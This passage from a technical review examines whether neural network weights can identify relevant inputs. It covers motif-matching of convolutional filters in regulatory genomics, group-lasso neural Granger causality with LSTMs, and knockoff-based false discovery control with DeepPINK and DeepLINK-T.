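Koo and Eddy repeated the comparison with human DNA, using experiments that recorded where the same 12 factors bind. The training set had about 270,000 sequences, each 1,000 letters long. Since nobody had planted motifs in these sequences, they counted a filter as relevant if it matched the known motif of one of the 12 factors.

| Network | AUROC | Filters matching a relevant motif |
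|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.918 | 2.0% |
| CNN-2 | 0.911 | 10.7% |
| CNN-4 | 0.907 | 50.7% |
| CNN-25 | 0.903 | 74.7% |
| CNN-100 | 0.889 | 74.0% |

Larger windows again produced more readable filters, and 62.5% of CNN-1's second-layer filters matched a relevant motif. This time, however, performance fell slightly as the windows grew. The AUROC was 0.015 lower for CNN-25 than for CNN-1. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to rare outcomes, fell more, from 0.626 to 0.580.

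Koo and Eddy attribute the loss to the greater variety of patterns in real DNA. A network with distributed filters can combine the same fragments in many ways, while one with localist filters can detect only about as many patterns as it has filters. CNN-25 reached an AUROC of 0.920 when they gave it 120 filters, which supports this explanation.

The match rates are harder to interpret than those for synthetic DNA. A filter that matches none of the 12 motifs may detect the motif of another protein that helps one of the factors bind, and a matching filter may have little influence on the predictions.

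### Matched filters that the network hardly uses

Kelley and colleagues measured a filter's influence separately from its resemblance. They replaced the filter's output with its average value everywhere and recorded how much the predictions changed. Except at the ends of the sequence, this is equivalent to setting all the next-layer weights that multiply the filter's output to zero and adjusting the biases. It is therefore a form of zero restriction on the weights leaving a filter instead of those inside it.

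Removing one filter tests whether the network uses that filter, which is a narrower question than whether it uses the motif. If 12 filters respond to parts of the CTCF motif, the other 11 may compensate when one is removed. To test whether the network uses the motif, the researcher would have to identify all 12 filters and remove them together.

*ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) reports filters that matched a known motif but had almost no influence on the prediction. The network, trained to predict the binding of 50 transcription factors, consists of many small units with one filter each, and its prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Several filters matched the CTCF motif but had negative weights for CTCF binding, as if the motif made binding less likely. However, these units contributed almost nothing to the prediction, and the sign and size of an output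 weight mean little when the unit it multiplies hardly responds.

The reverse question is whether a filter's response is related to the outcome. *Deciphering RNA modification and post-transcriptional regulation with NetRNApan* (2025) reports a network that predicts chemical changes to RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA. Its motif score compares how strongly each of 256 filters responds to RNA with and without the change, and it classed 135 of them as informative. A difference in response is evidence that the filter's pattern is associated with the outcome, but, as in the hand-built network with 32 planted motifs, it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the filter.

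### Motifs that recur across 1,000 networks

Training starts from random weights, so a match in one network may not appear in the next. In *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by training 1,000 networks. They studied pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, to understand how inherited DNA differences affect the risk of type 2 diabetes. Their networks predicted 30 measurements of gene regulation from stretches of 1,000 DNA letters. The networks had ten designs that differed in the number and width of the filters.

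They used Tomtom to compare each network's first-layer filters with a motif database, at a false discovery rate of 5%. They kept a motif only if it appeared in at least 50 networks, which left 373 motifs. The most frequent was the motif for the protein FOXA1, which appeared in 838 networks, and CTCF's appeared in 833. The list included the motifs of all six transcription factors whose binding was among the training measurements. It also included motifs of several factors that biologists knew to be important in the pancreas but whose binding was not in the training data.

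Recurrence is good evidence that a motif isn't an accident of one set of starting weights, but it doesn't rule out errors that all the networks share. Related proteins often have very similar motifs, so the same filter may match several of them. The match for JUND, for example, also resembled the motifs of JUNB, FOS and FOSL1, and training more networks can't show which of these proteins binds there. The threshold was also lenient, since a motif could be absent from 95% of the networks and still count as recurrent.

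On average, 29 of a network's 320 first-layer filters matched a known motif. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues counted 177 as informative, meaning that their response varied between sequences, and suggested that the unmatched ones might represent unknown motifs. Koo and Eddy's results suggest that many may instead contain fragments of known motifs. A varying response also doesn't show that a filter affects the network's predictions.

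The strongest evidence in the islet study came from changing the input. Two DNA differences near the gene *PROX1* are almost always inherited together, so patient data could not separate their effects. The networks predicted that one would reduce gene regulation by damaging the motif of the protein HNF1B. In a laboratory test on human insulin-producing cells, that change significantly reduced activity (p = 0.0001), while the other had no significant effect (p = 0.15). The experiment supports the networks' prediction about a particular DNA letter, but that prediction doesn't depend on any filter matching the HNF1B motif.

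Researchers still use filter matching. *WTKO-CNN* (Dey, 2026) trained networks to distinguish DNA accessible in normal mouse cells from DNA accessible in cells lacking a particular gene. Dey trained each network five times, kept short sequences that recurred across the runs, and used Tomtom to compare the resulting motifs with a database. The network has 64 first-layer filters ten letters wide, pooling windows of two positions, and second-layer filters wide enough to combine motif fragments. This design is close to the one in which Koo and Eddy found almost no whole motifs.

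Dey counted matches with a p-value below 0.05. If this threshold wasn't corrected for database size, each filter would have about 25 chance matches in a database of 500 motifs. Dey also searched for motifs using the letters to which the predictions were most sensitive. In cells lacking the gene for the protein RelA, both methods identified the same family of transcription factors, which includes FOS and JUN. This agreement is more persuasive than the filter matches alone, although both methods used the same network design and data.

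### Networks designed for readable filters

Larger pooling windows make filters more readable by discarding information about position. Some researchers instead build readability into the filters or the training.

In ExplaiNN, each unit has its own filter and its own small network, and the units' outputs are combined only in the final sum. A unit whose weight for CTCF binding is zero has no effect on that prediction. This separation restores a correspondence between each unit's parameters and the pattern it has learned. Novakovsky and colleagues rank the units by their contributions instead of testing whether these weights are zero. Several units can also learn the same motif, so removing that motif would mean removing all of them.

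However, ExplaiNN can't represent interactions between motifs, such as two proteins binding more strongly when they are close together. On data about gene activity in fruit flies, its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.61 for one class of DNA regions and 0.71 for another, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for a conventional convolutional network.

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, present ARGMINN, which allows such interactions. Its first layer is an ordinary set of filters, and later layers combine their responses according to the motifs' order and spacing. To make each filter learn a different motif, training adds a penalty for overlap. At each position, it identifies the filter with the strongest response. Any other filter that responds nearby incurs a cost, which is the product of three quantities:

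- the other filter's response;
- the total size of its weights where the two filters overlap;
- the total size of the strongest filter's weights in the same place.

The penalty is zero if either filter has only zero weights in the overlap, so two filters can't both respond to the same letters without being penalized. A second penalty, on the absolute size of every weight, removes weights that contribute little. Together the penalties encourage a one-to-one correspondence between motifs and filters but don't guarantee it. Filters may still overlap after training if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, and two filters can each detect part of a long motif without overlapping.

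Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN with a standard convolutional network, a method based on importance scores, and ExplaiNN. ARGMINN generally missed the fewest relevant motifs and found the fewest duplicates. In simulated data, where only motifs were informative, it also made the most accurate predictions. On experimental data, its accuracy was competitive with the standard network's but not better. In a simulation of a motif whose two halves must appear in the right order and direction, ARGMINN classified 90.9% of sequences correctly, compared with 73.4% for ExplaiNN.

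They also showed why unreadable filters can be a practical problem. A standard network recognized sequences containing the motif of the protein SPI1 with 88% accuracy. When they constructed sequences without the motif but with short strings that strongly activated the network's filters, accuracy fell to 55%. The network had been using fragments that usually accompany the motif but can also occur without it.

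Tseng and colleagues say the motifs can be read from the weights. But to compare methods, they built each motif from test sequences that activated the filter, so the data still influenced the result. *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts* (2022) removes that step by constraining each filter to be a motif. This makes the filter's meaning clearer but doesn't show whether the network uses the filter.

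### Starting from the important letters

In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe a method that does not require finding the right filter. TF-MoDISco starts from an importance score for each letter in a sequence, which estimates how much that letter raised or lowered the prediction. One simple score is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input. The gradient takes every layer into account, so a motif can receive high scores even if its fragments are spread over many filters.

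The method adds up the scores in short windows and keeps windows whose totals are unusually high or low. It sets the threshold to meet a chosen false discovery rate, using either scores from shuffled sequences or a mathematical model of the noise. But by default, if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of windows pass, the program changes the threshold to bring the share within those limits, and the chosen false discovery rate no longer applies. The method then compares the selected segments, groups similar ones and combines each group into a motif.

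Koo and Eddy note that importance scores are noisy and describe one sequence at a time, so high scores can fall on letters with no biological role. In Tseng and colleagues' comparison, TF-MoDISco recovered many relevant motifs but also many duplicates and patterns that matched nothing relevant. Novakovsky and colleagues applied both TF-MoDISco and filter matching to a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. TF-MoDISco recovered 20 of 33 types of motif, only one more than filter matching.

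Large projects now use importance scores routinely. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) describes 945 networks covering 189 human cell types and derives motifs from the regions that contributed most to the predictions. Researchers still use Tomtom to name the segments they find. *Tomtom-lite* (Schreiber, 2025) presents a faster version that labelled 634,776 segments in about 20 minutes. The labels still depend on resemblance to known motifs, so a segment that strongly affects the prediction can be given the wrong protein's name.

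## Selecting the inputs of an LSTM by shrinking their weights to zero

Researchers have to search a trained convolutional network for a filter that detects a DNA motif, because no filter is assigned to the motif in advance. In a recurrent network, each input variable has its own weights from the start, one column in each input matrix. *Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018) uses these columns to determine which of many time series help to predict another.

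### Predicting one series from the past of another

The economist Clive Granger introduced Granger causality, a relationship between time series, in 1969. Temperature Granger-causes electricity demand if past temperatures improve the forecast of demand. *An Introduction to Stochastic Deep Learning* explains that, with more than two series, the definition usually also accounts for the histories of all the other recorded series. Despite its name, Granger causality concerns prediction and doesn't establish that temperature affects demand, since an unrecorded series that drives both could also produce it.

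The classical approach predicts each series as a weighted sum of the recent values of all the series. If the sum goes back five hours, temperature has five coefficients in the equation for demand, one for each lag. Temperature Granger-causes demand if and only if at least one of the five is nonzero. Statisticians test this by comparing the model's fit with and without past temperatures, which gives a p-value. Tank and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a neural network so the effects can be nonlinear.

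### A separate network for each output

Forecasters often train one network to predict all the series together. Suppose the network predicts both demand and humidity. Temperature's column of weights feeds the hidden units, which feed both outputs, so setting the column to zero removes temperature from both forecasts. For temperature to help predict demand but not humidity, every route from temperature to the humidity output must be cut or cancel out, which also depends on the later weights.

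Tank and colleagues therefore train a separate network for each output, so that each pair of input and output series has its own column. With 100 series, there are 100 networks and 10,000 columns, including those that link a series to its own past. This design also lets each output depend on different lags, but the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of series, as Bi, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *UnCLe*.

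### Selecting series and selecting lags

The method has two versions. *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (2017), by the same group, used only feedforward networks, which have no hidden state and receive the last K values of every series at once. The 2018 paper added LSTMs, which receive the values one time step at a time. In the table, H is the number of hidden units.

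| | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that multiply series j | H for each lag, H × K in total | 4H, reused at every lag |
| Series j is irrelevant if | all H × K weights are zero | all 4H weights are zero |
| Series j is irrelevant at lag 2 if | the H weights for lag 2 are zero | no group of weights corresponds to this |
| Longest lag | The researcher must choose K | The network learns how long to remember |

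Tank and colleagues stack the LSTM's four input matrices into a single matrix W with 4H rows and one column per series. With 100 hidden units, each column contains 400 weights. Training minimizes the squared prediction error plus a group lasso penalty, which is λ times the sum of the columns' Euclidean norms. Because each column is one group, the penalty can shrink all its weights to zero together, which removes that series from all the gates.

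In the feedforward version, each lag also has its own group of weights, so the penalty can select lags as well. For a series with three lags, the hierarchical version of the penalty is

λ(‖(w₁, w₂, w₃)‖ + ‖(w₂, w₃)‖ + ‖w₃‖)

where wₖ contains the weights for lag k and ‖ ‖ again stands for length. The weights for lag 3 appear in all three terms and those for lag 1 in only one, so the longest lags tend to disappear first. This penalty can find where a series stops mattering, but it is unsuitable for a series that matters only at lag 3, because it keeps the shorter lags too. A mixed penalty, which adds a separate term for each lag to the term for the whole series, can drop lags in any order.

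Tank and colleagues compared these penalties on simulated data while increasing the number of lags available to the network from 5 to 20. They scored each penalty by AUROC, the probability, in percent, that a real link between two series ranks above a false one. The hierarchical penalty scored 95.5 with 5 lags and 95.2 with 20, while ordinary group lasso fell from 88.1 to 80.5. A researcher using the hierarchical penalty can therefore choose a large K without losing much accuracy.

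The hierarchical penalty can't be applied directly to an LSTM, because an LSTM uses the same weights at every lag. Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, instead multiply each input by two extra numbers, vⱼ for its series and qₖ for its lag. Penalizing these numbers can remove a series or a lag. In simulated linear data where the true lags were 1 to 3 or 3 to 5, the method recovered them when it had enough data. The extra numbers in effect give each time step its own parameter again, but the window must be fixed. All the series also share the same qₖ, so the method can show that lag 2 is irrelevant to demand, but not that temperature matters only at lag 1 and humidity only at lag 2.

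### How the weights reach exactly zero

Ordinary gradient descent rarely reaches the columns of zeros that group lasso favours. At every step, the penalty pulls each column towards zero by the step size times λ. If that distance is 0.05 and a column has length 0.03, the pull carries the column past zero to a length of 0.02 in the opposite direction, and the next step can carry it back.

Proximal gradient descent splits each update in two. It first takes an ordinary step to reduce the prediction error, then shrinks each column according to

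Wⱼ ← max(0, 1 − γλ/‖Wⱼ‖) · Wⱼ

where Wⱼ is column j, ‖Wⱼ‖ is its length and γ is the step size. If γλ = 0.05, a column of length 0.30 shrinks to 0.25, while one of length 0.03 becomes exactly zero. It can grow again only if the next step on the prediction error moves it by more than 0.05. A zero column therefore stays at zero as long as the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that column is no longer than λ.

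In Tank and colleagues' comparison, Adam, a popular training method that adapts its step sizes, was faster and gave similar accuracy. But it leaves small nonzero weights, so the researcher has to choose a threshold below which a column counts as zero. Horváth and colleagues use Adam anyway because it makes training easier, and they choose the threshold by inspecting the results.

Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*, criticize the original method for needing a threshold below which weights count as zero, since later layers could amplify the small weights that remain. This is a fair objection to training with Adam, but Tank and colleagues used proximal steps in their main experiments, which can set weights to exactly zero.

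Horváth and colleagues point out that later layers can also weaken the penalty. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, dividing all the first-layer weights and biases by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. This reduces the penalty to a tenth of its value without setting any column to zero. With tanh units, the predictions stay approximately the same only when signals are small. To prevent this rescaling from weakening the penalty, Horváth and colleagues divide the unpenalized weights by their norm, so that multiplying them by a constant has no effect.

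### Why an irrelevant series should have a zero column

Tank and colleagues acknowledge that a zero column is sufficient but not necessary for an input to be irrelevant, because nonzero weights can cancel out, as they can in a fully connected network. They respond that the penalty makes training favour networks that give irrelevant inputs zero weights.

If an LSTM ignores an input series, setting that series' column of weights to zero reduces the penalty without changing the predictions, as with a colour channel. The network with the lowest total of error and penalty therefore has only zeros in the column of any series it ignores. The argument fails for a single time step, as it did for a single pixel.

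But training may not find the network with the lowest total. Even the slowest of the optimizers that Tank and colleagues tried guarantees only a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the total. The network may also use an irrelevant series to fit noise, and its predictions then depend on that series. Tank and colleagues rely on simulations and, unlike Dinh and Ho, don't prove that their penalty selects the right inputs in large samples.

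### Results on simulated climate and gene data

The main simulation uses Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 20 variables arranged in a circle. Each variable changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

so it depends on itself and three neighbours, and 80 of the 400 possible links are real. Larger values of the constant F make the system more chaotic. The table gives average AUROC over five random starting points, from the version that Tank, Covert and colleagues (2022) published in a journal. All the networks had 100 hidden units.

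| F | Time points | Feedforward | LSTM | LSTM with attention weights | LSTM retrained without each series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 47.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 96.6 | 93.4 | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 85.5 | 50.1 |
| 40 | 250 | 84.0 | 75.1 | 53.6 | 50.1 |
| 40 | 500 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 59.0 | 49.1 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 95.5 | 94.4 | 69.0 | 51.1 |

The feedforward version did better in all of these settings, though the gap narrowed with more data. The LSTM did better on simulated linear data in which each series depended on the last two values of itself and three others. It scored 92.5 to the feedforward version's 88.3 with 500 time points, and 97.8 to 95.1 with 1,000. When only the last value mattered, the feedforward version did better.

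The last two columns of the table show alternatives that don't penalize the input weights. One uses attention weights, which the network computes to emphasize parts of its input. The other, which did no better than guessing, retrains the network without each series in turn and measures how much the error increases. Tank and colleagues suggest that these unpenalized networks overfitted and that the remaining series could often make up for the missing one.

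More hidden units improved the LSTM's ranking. At F = 40 with 1,000 time points, its AUROC rose from 86.9 with five units to 95.2 with 100, although each figure comes from a single run. Extra units can make a network easier to train but its weights harder to test, as they did in McInerney and Burke's simulations.

Tank and colleagues also used five datasets from DREAM3, a public competition in reconstructing gene networks. Each contains the simulated activity of 100 genes in bacteria or yeast, in 46 series of 21 time points. The LSTM had a higher AUROC on all five than the feedforward version and three earlier methods. Tank and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefited from its longer memory and from using more of the data, since the feedforward network can't predict the first K points of a series. With K = 2, however, the LSTM predicted 920 points and the feedforward network 874, only 5%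 fewer.

Horváth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam and their own settings. The feedforward version did better in their results, which are areas under the precision-recall curve multiplied by 100.

| | E. coli 1 | E. coli 2 | Yeast 1 | Yeast 2 | Yeast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 29.2 | 29.8 | 27.6 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Feedforward, two hidden layers | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.4 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
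| LSTM, two layers | 30.8 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| LSTM, one layer | 23.7 | 23.4 | 32.1 | 19.5 | 20.2 |

The linear model beat the one-layer LSTM on three of the five datasets. Horváth and colleagues believe that more tuning would help the LSTMs. They also found that the linear model often ranked links well even though it almost always predicted worst. A good ranking doesn't require a good forecast, because the penalty leaves a series in if the model predicts even slightly better with it than without it.

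### Later methods and comparisons

The feedforward version remains a common benchmark. Bi and colleagues compared it with nine other methods, including their own, which shuffles one series in time and measures how much worse the predictions of the other series become. On an easy Lorenz-96 dataset with 20 series, the feedforward version scored 99.4 and the shuffling method 99.9. With 100 series and stronger chaos, the scores fell to 81.4 and 92.2. On simulated financial data, they were 61.9 and 98.7, and even a linear model scored 63.0. Bi and colleagues did not test the LSTM version.

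Poonia and colleagues replace the LSTM with xLSTM, a newer variant, and let training adjust the strength of the penalty for each series. At F = 10 with 250 time points, their method scored 99.6, compared with 86.6 and 81.3 for Tank and colleagues' two versions, as reported in the original paper. But Bi and colleagues got 99.4 with the feedforward version on a dataset with the same F, number of series and length, so much of the apparent improvement may be due to differences in training or simulation. At F = 40, the new method scored below the original LSTM with 250 and 1,000 time points and about the same with 500. It also uses the same input weights at every lag, and Poonia and colleagues leave the selection of lags to future work.

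Other researchers have returned to a single network for all outputs. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, agree that the weights of a joint network don't readily show which series affects which. They instead hide one series at a time from the trained network and compare its prediction errors. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* penalizes the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. As in Horel and Giesecke's test, each slope describes one input's effect on one output, even when all the outputs share the same hidden layers. But in Bi and colleagues' comparison, the Jacobian method ranked links less accurately than the feedforward version on four of five datasets.

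Relationships that change over time are a problem for any method that relies on one fixed column. *CausalMoE* (2026) notes that most neural methods assume that the same process generates the data throughout. If temperature affects demand only in summer, its column still has to be nonzero all year, and you can't tell from the column's length that the effect is limited to summer.

### A ranking without error rates

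AUROC measures how well a method ranks real links above false ones, but it doesn't provide a cutoff between them. The LSTM's score of 96.0 on Lorenz-96 means the average real link still ranked below about 13 of the 320 false ones. Tank and colleagues obtained their rankings by trying many values of λ. In an analysis of human motion, where the true links are unknown, they show graphs for several values and suggest cross-validation to choose one. Cross-validation picks the λ whose model best predicts held-out data, but that λ may be too small to remove every irrelevant series. Plain group lasso also kept irrelevant inputs in Dinh and Ho's simulations.

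Other ways of setting the cutoff have the same weakness. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), which uses the feedforward version to find faulty sensors, keeps, for each output, the inputs whose scores exceed a chosen quantile. This fixes in advance the share of inputs kept, even if none of them is relevant.

A p-value would require knowing how large the weights of an irrelevant series tend to be by chance. With proximal training, this means knowing how often the gradient for such a series would exceed λ. That frequency depends on the noise, the length of the data and what the rest of the network has learned. Tank and colleagues don't derive it, so their method has no known Type I error or false discovery rate. Horváth and colleagues say their own version gives "only point estimates" and list control of false positives as future work.

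## Using LSTM weights as a score, with artificial control variables

The knockoffs method is designed to provide the error control that group lasso lacks. For each variable, the researcher makes an artificial copy that adds no information about the outcome, then uses the copies' scores to judge the originals'.

### An artificial copy of every variable

Candès and colleagues set two requirements for the copies. First, the copies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the original variables contain. Making them without looking at the outcome guarantees this. Second, the copies must satisfy the swap property, which means that exchanging any variables with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged. For example, if temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0.6, the copy of temperature must also have a correlation of 0.6 with humidity.

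Shuffling the temperature readings would not produce such a copy because it would remove their correlation with humidity. Mandel and Barnett's permutation test has this problem.

An exact duplicate of a variable would have the swap property, but it would be useless as a control because nothing could distinguish it from the original. The copy should therefore differ from the original as much as the swap property allows. When two normally distributed variables are treated alike, the lowest possible correlation between each variable and its copy is 0.2 if the variables have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.8 if they have a correlation of 0.9. Strongly correlated variables therefore have copies that closely resemble them, which makes relevant variables harder to detect.

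### Estimating false discoveries from the copies

The researcher trains a model on the original variables and their copies together, then computes a score Zⱼ for each variable j and Z̃ⱼ for its copy. The simplest comparison is the difference Dⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ. This difference must have the sign-flip property, which means that swapping the data for variable j and its copy before training reverses the sign of Dⱼ and leaves the other differences unchanged.

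For an irrelevant variable, this exchange doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, including the outcome. The exchange reverses the sign of Dⱼ, so positive and negative values are equally likely. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the differences, the signs for irrelevant variables behave like independent coin flips. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables have large positive ones.

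For a target false discovery rate q, the rule is to select every variable with Dⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold at which

(1 + number of variables with Dⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of variables with Dⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose 12 variables have the differences 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, −6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1, and the target is 0.2.

| Threshold t | Variables with Dⱼ ≥ t | Variables with Dⱼ ≤ −t | Estimated false discovery rate |
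|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 2, so the researcher selects ten variables. Adding 1 to the numerator keeps the false discovery rate at or below q at any sample size, provided that the copies are exact and the observations are independent. As a result, the procedure selects either no variables or at least five when the target is 0.2, and either none or at least 20 when it is 0.05. The guarantee covers the average proportion of false selections and doesn't provide a p-value for any individual variable.

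### DeepPINK: a pair of weights for each variable

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed the variables and copies into an ordinary fully connected network and used its weights as scores. This often had very little power. They then added a pairwise layer in front of the network, with one unit per variable that computes

zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ

where x̃ⱼ is the copy of xⱼ. The two weights start with the same value, and training can then favour one over the other.

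To calculate the scores, they multiply the weights along each route from unit j to the output and add up the products, which gives a number wⱼ. The variable's score is zⱼwⱼ and the copy's is z̃ⱼwⱼ. They compare the squares:

Dⱼ = (zⱼwⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼwⱼ)² = wⱼ²(zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²)

Whether the variable scores higher than its copy therefore depends only on zⱼ and z̃ⱼ. The weights in the rest of the network affect only the size of the difference.

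The table shows results from simulations with 1,000 observations and ten relevant variables, in which the outcome depended on the cube of a weighted sum. The target rate was 0.2, and each figure is an average over 20 datasets.

| Number of variables | Ordinary network: false discovery rate | Ordinary network: power | DeepPINK: false discovery rate | DeepPINK: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
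| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Both networks kept their false discovery rates below the target, but the ordinary network missed most of the relevant variables once there were 200 or more. In simulations with a linear outcome, its rate reached 0.29 with 400 variables. This may be partly due to chance, since there were only 20 datasets, and partly to the copies, which relied on estimated correlations.

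### DeepLINK-T: a score from the four gates

Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepLINK-T*, extend this approach to LSTMs. They assume that each variable is the sum of influences it shares with other variables and noise of its own. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an LSTM autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction estimates the shared influences. Adding fresh noise, with the same variance as the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, produces the copies.
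2. Train a second network on the variables and copies to predict the outcome. It has a pairwise layer, a dense layer, an LSTM layer and an output layer.
3. For each of the three gates and the candidate value, multiply the weights along every route from unit j through the dense layer, the corresponding input matrix and the output layer. Add up the products to get four numbers, v₁ to v₄.
4. Multiply these numbers by zⱼ and calculate the length of the result, Zⱼ = √((zⱼv₁)² + (zⱼv₂)² + (zⱼv₃)² + (zⱼv₄)²). Do the same with z̃ⱼ to get the copy's score.
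5. Calculate Dⱼ = Zⱼ² − Z̃ⱼ² and apply the selection rule.

Suppose the four numbers are 1, 2, 2 and 0, so their length is 3. If zⱼ = 0.5 and z̃ⱼ = 0.2, the scores are 1.5 and 0.6, and Dⱼ is 2.25 − 0.36 = 1.89. As in DeepPINK, the sign of Dⱼ depends only on the pair of weights.

The formula includes the LSTM's four input matrices but none of its recurrent ones. Two networks that differ only in their recurrent weights would have the same scores, even if one remembered inputs for 100 steps and the other forgot them immediately. The pair of weights for temperature also applies at every time step, so DeepLINK-T can select temperature as a variable but can't show whether the 3 a.m. reading matters.

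### A weight as a score and a weight as a hypothesis

The null hypothesis in the Wald test of a column is that the true values of its weights are zero, so the test needs feature-parameter correspondence, weights that the data can determine, and a known sampling distribution. With knockoffs, the null hypothesis is that the variable adds no information about the outcome once the other variables are known. The weights serve only as a score, so two networks that compute the same function may lead to different selections without invalidating the guarantee.

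Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, explain that the score can be arbitrarily complicated. A researcher could even fit two kinds of model and use the scores from whichever predicts better, as long as swapping a variable with its copy also swaps their scores.

A score can therefore be misleading without causing false discoveries. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The products of the weights along the two routes are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. DeepPINK would give x a score of zero and never select it, even though the output depends on x. DeepLINK-T has a similar weakness because a product of weights doesn't capture the effect of a forget gate, which multiplies what is in memory. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that the validity of knockoffs doesn't depend on the model, but their power depends entirely on the score.

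*GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) proves the sign-flip property for a score based on first-layer weights. Exchanging two input columns has the same effect on the predictions as exchanging their weights. If training treats both sets of weights alike, training on the exchanged data gives the same network with those weights exchanged. A score like this still requires each variable and its copy to have their own weights, but an irrelevant variable's weights don't have to be zero.

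The starting weights matter for the same reason. If the originals always started with larger weights than their copies, they would score higher too often, and the error rate would rise. Random starting weights drawn from the same distribution would favour neither on average, but they would add noise to each comparison and reduce power. Zuo and colleagues recommend starting each pair with identical weights.

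### Inaccurate copies

Making an exact copy of a variable requires knowing the distribution of the input variables, which researchers usually have to estimate. Barber and colleagues measure the resulting error for each variable as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed values and their probability after exchanging the variable with its copy. The false discovery rate is then at most q·e^ε, where q is the target rate, plus the probability that at least one irrelevant variable has an error above ε. For a target of 0.2, q·e^ε is 0.22 when ε is 0.1 and 0.33 when ε is 0.5.

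The error adds up over observations, so larger datasets generally require more accurate copies. The bound describes the worst case, and actual error rates may be much lower. *ARK* (2023) cites extensive empirical evidence that knockoffs work well with estimated distributions.

Some variables are unusually hard to copy. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to the features found by sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity using many learned features, most of them zero for any given input. It presents normally distributed copies as a practical choice for continuous features, but these copies are almost never exactly zero, so they are easy to distinguish from features that usually are.

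Zou and Tian's experiments show that a poor score and a poor copy cause different problems. One simulation used exact copies of 100 relevant and 400 irrelevant variables. When the correlation between neighbouring variables was 0.8, DeepPINK kept the false discovery rate below the target, but only because it selected almost nothing. Another experiment combined real smartphone sensor readings with a simulated outcome, which required approximate copies. DeepPINK's false discovery rate often exceeded the target, while the rate for Zou and Tian's own method stayed below it. When copies are inaccurate, the choice of score can affect the error rate as well as power.

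Their score is the length of each variable's column of first-layer weights, averaged over penalties of different strengths and shapes. They also tested it on data about HIV mutations and drug resistance, with a target rate of 0.05. On average, they found 22% of the known resistance mutations, compared with 19% using a linear method and none using DeepPINK. Lu and colleagues had used DeepPINK to find 18 mutations for one of these drugs, all on the list of known mutations, but their target was 0.2 and they made the copies differently.

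The standard proof assumes independent observations, but successive readings in a time series usually depend on each other. *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (2021) deals with this by analysing subsamples of the series and combining the results. It gives conditions under which the false discovery rate approaches the target as the data grow. Zuo and colleagues say that this theory doesn't specifically cover their setting, and they rely on simulations rather than a proof of their own.

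### Simulated series and infant gut bacteria

The main simulations of DeepLINK-T used a single series of 1,000 time points with ten relevant variables and a target false discovery rate of 0.2. With 500 variables, power was low if training lasted fewer than 300 passes through the data. After more than 500 passes, the false discovery rate stayed below the target whether the autoencoder compressed its input to one number or 64. The data had three shared influences, so the compressed size didn't have to match the number of influences.

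Zuo and colleagues then compared DeepLINK-T with DeepLINK, an earlier version without LSTMs, on 50 simulated datasets per setting. When the variables were linear functions of the shared influences, both methods met the target, and DeepLINK-T had higher power in all but one setting. When the relationship was nonlinear, only DeepLINK-T met the target.

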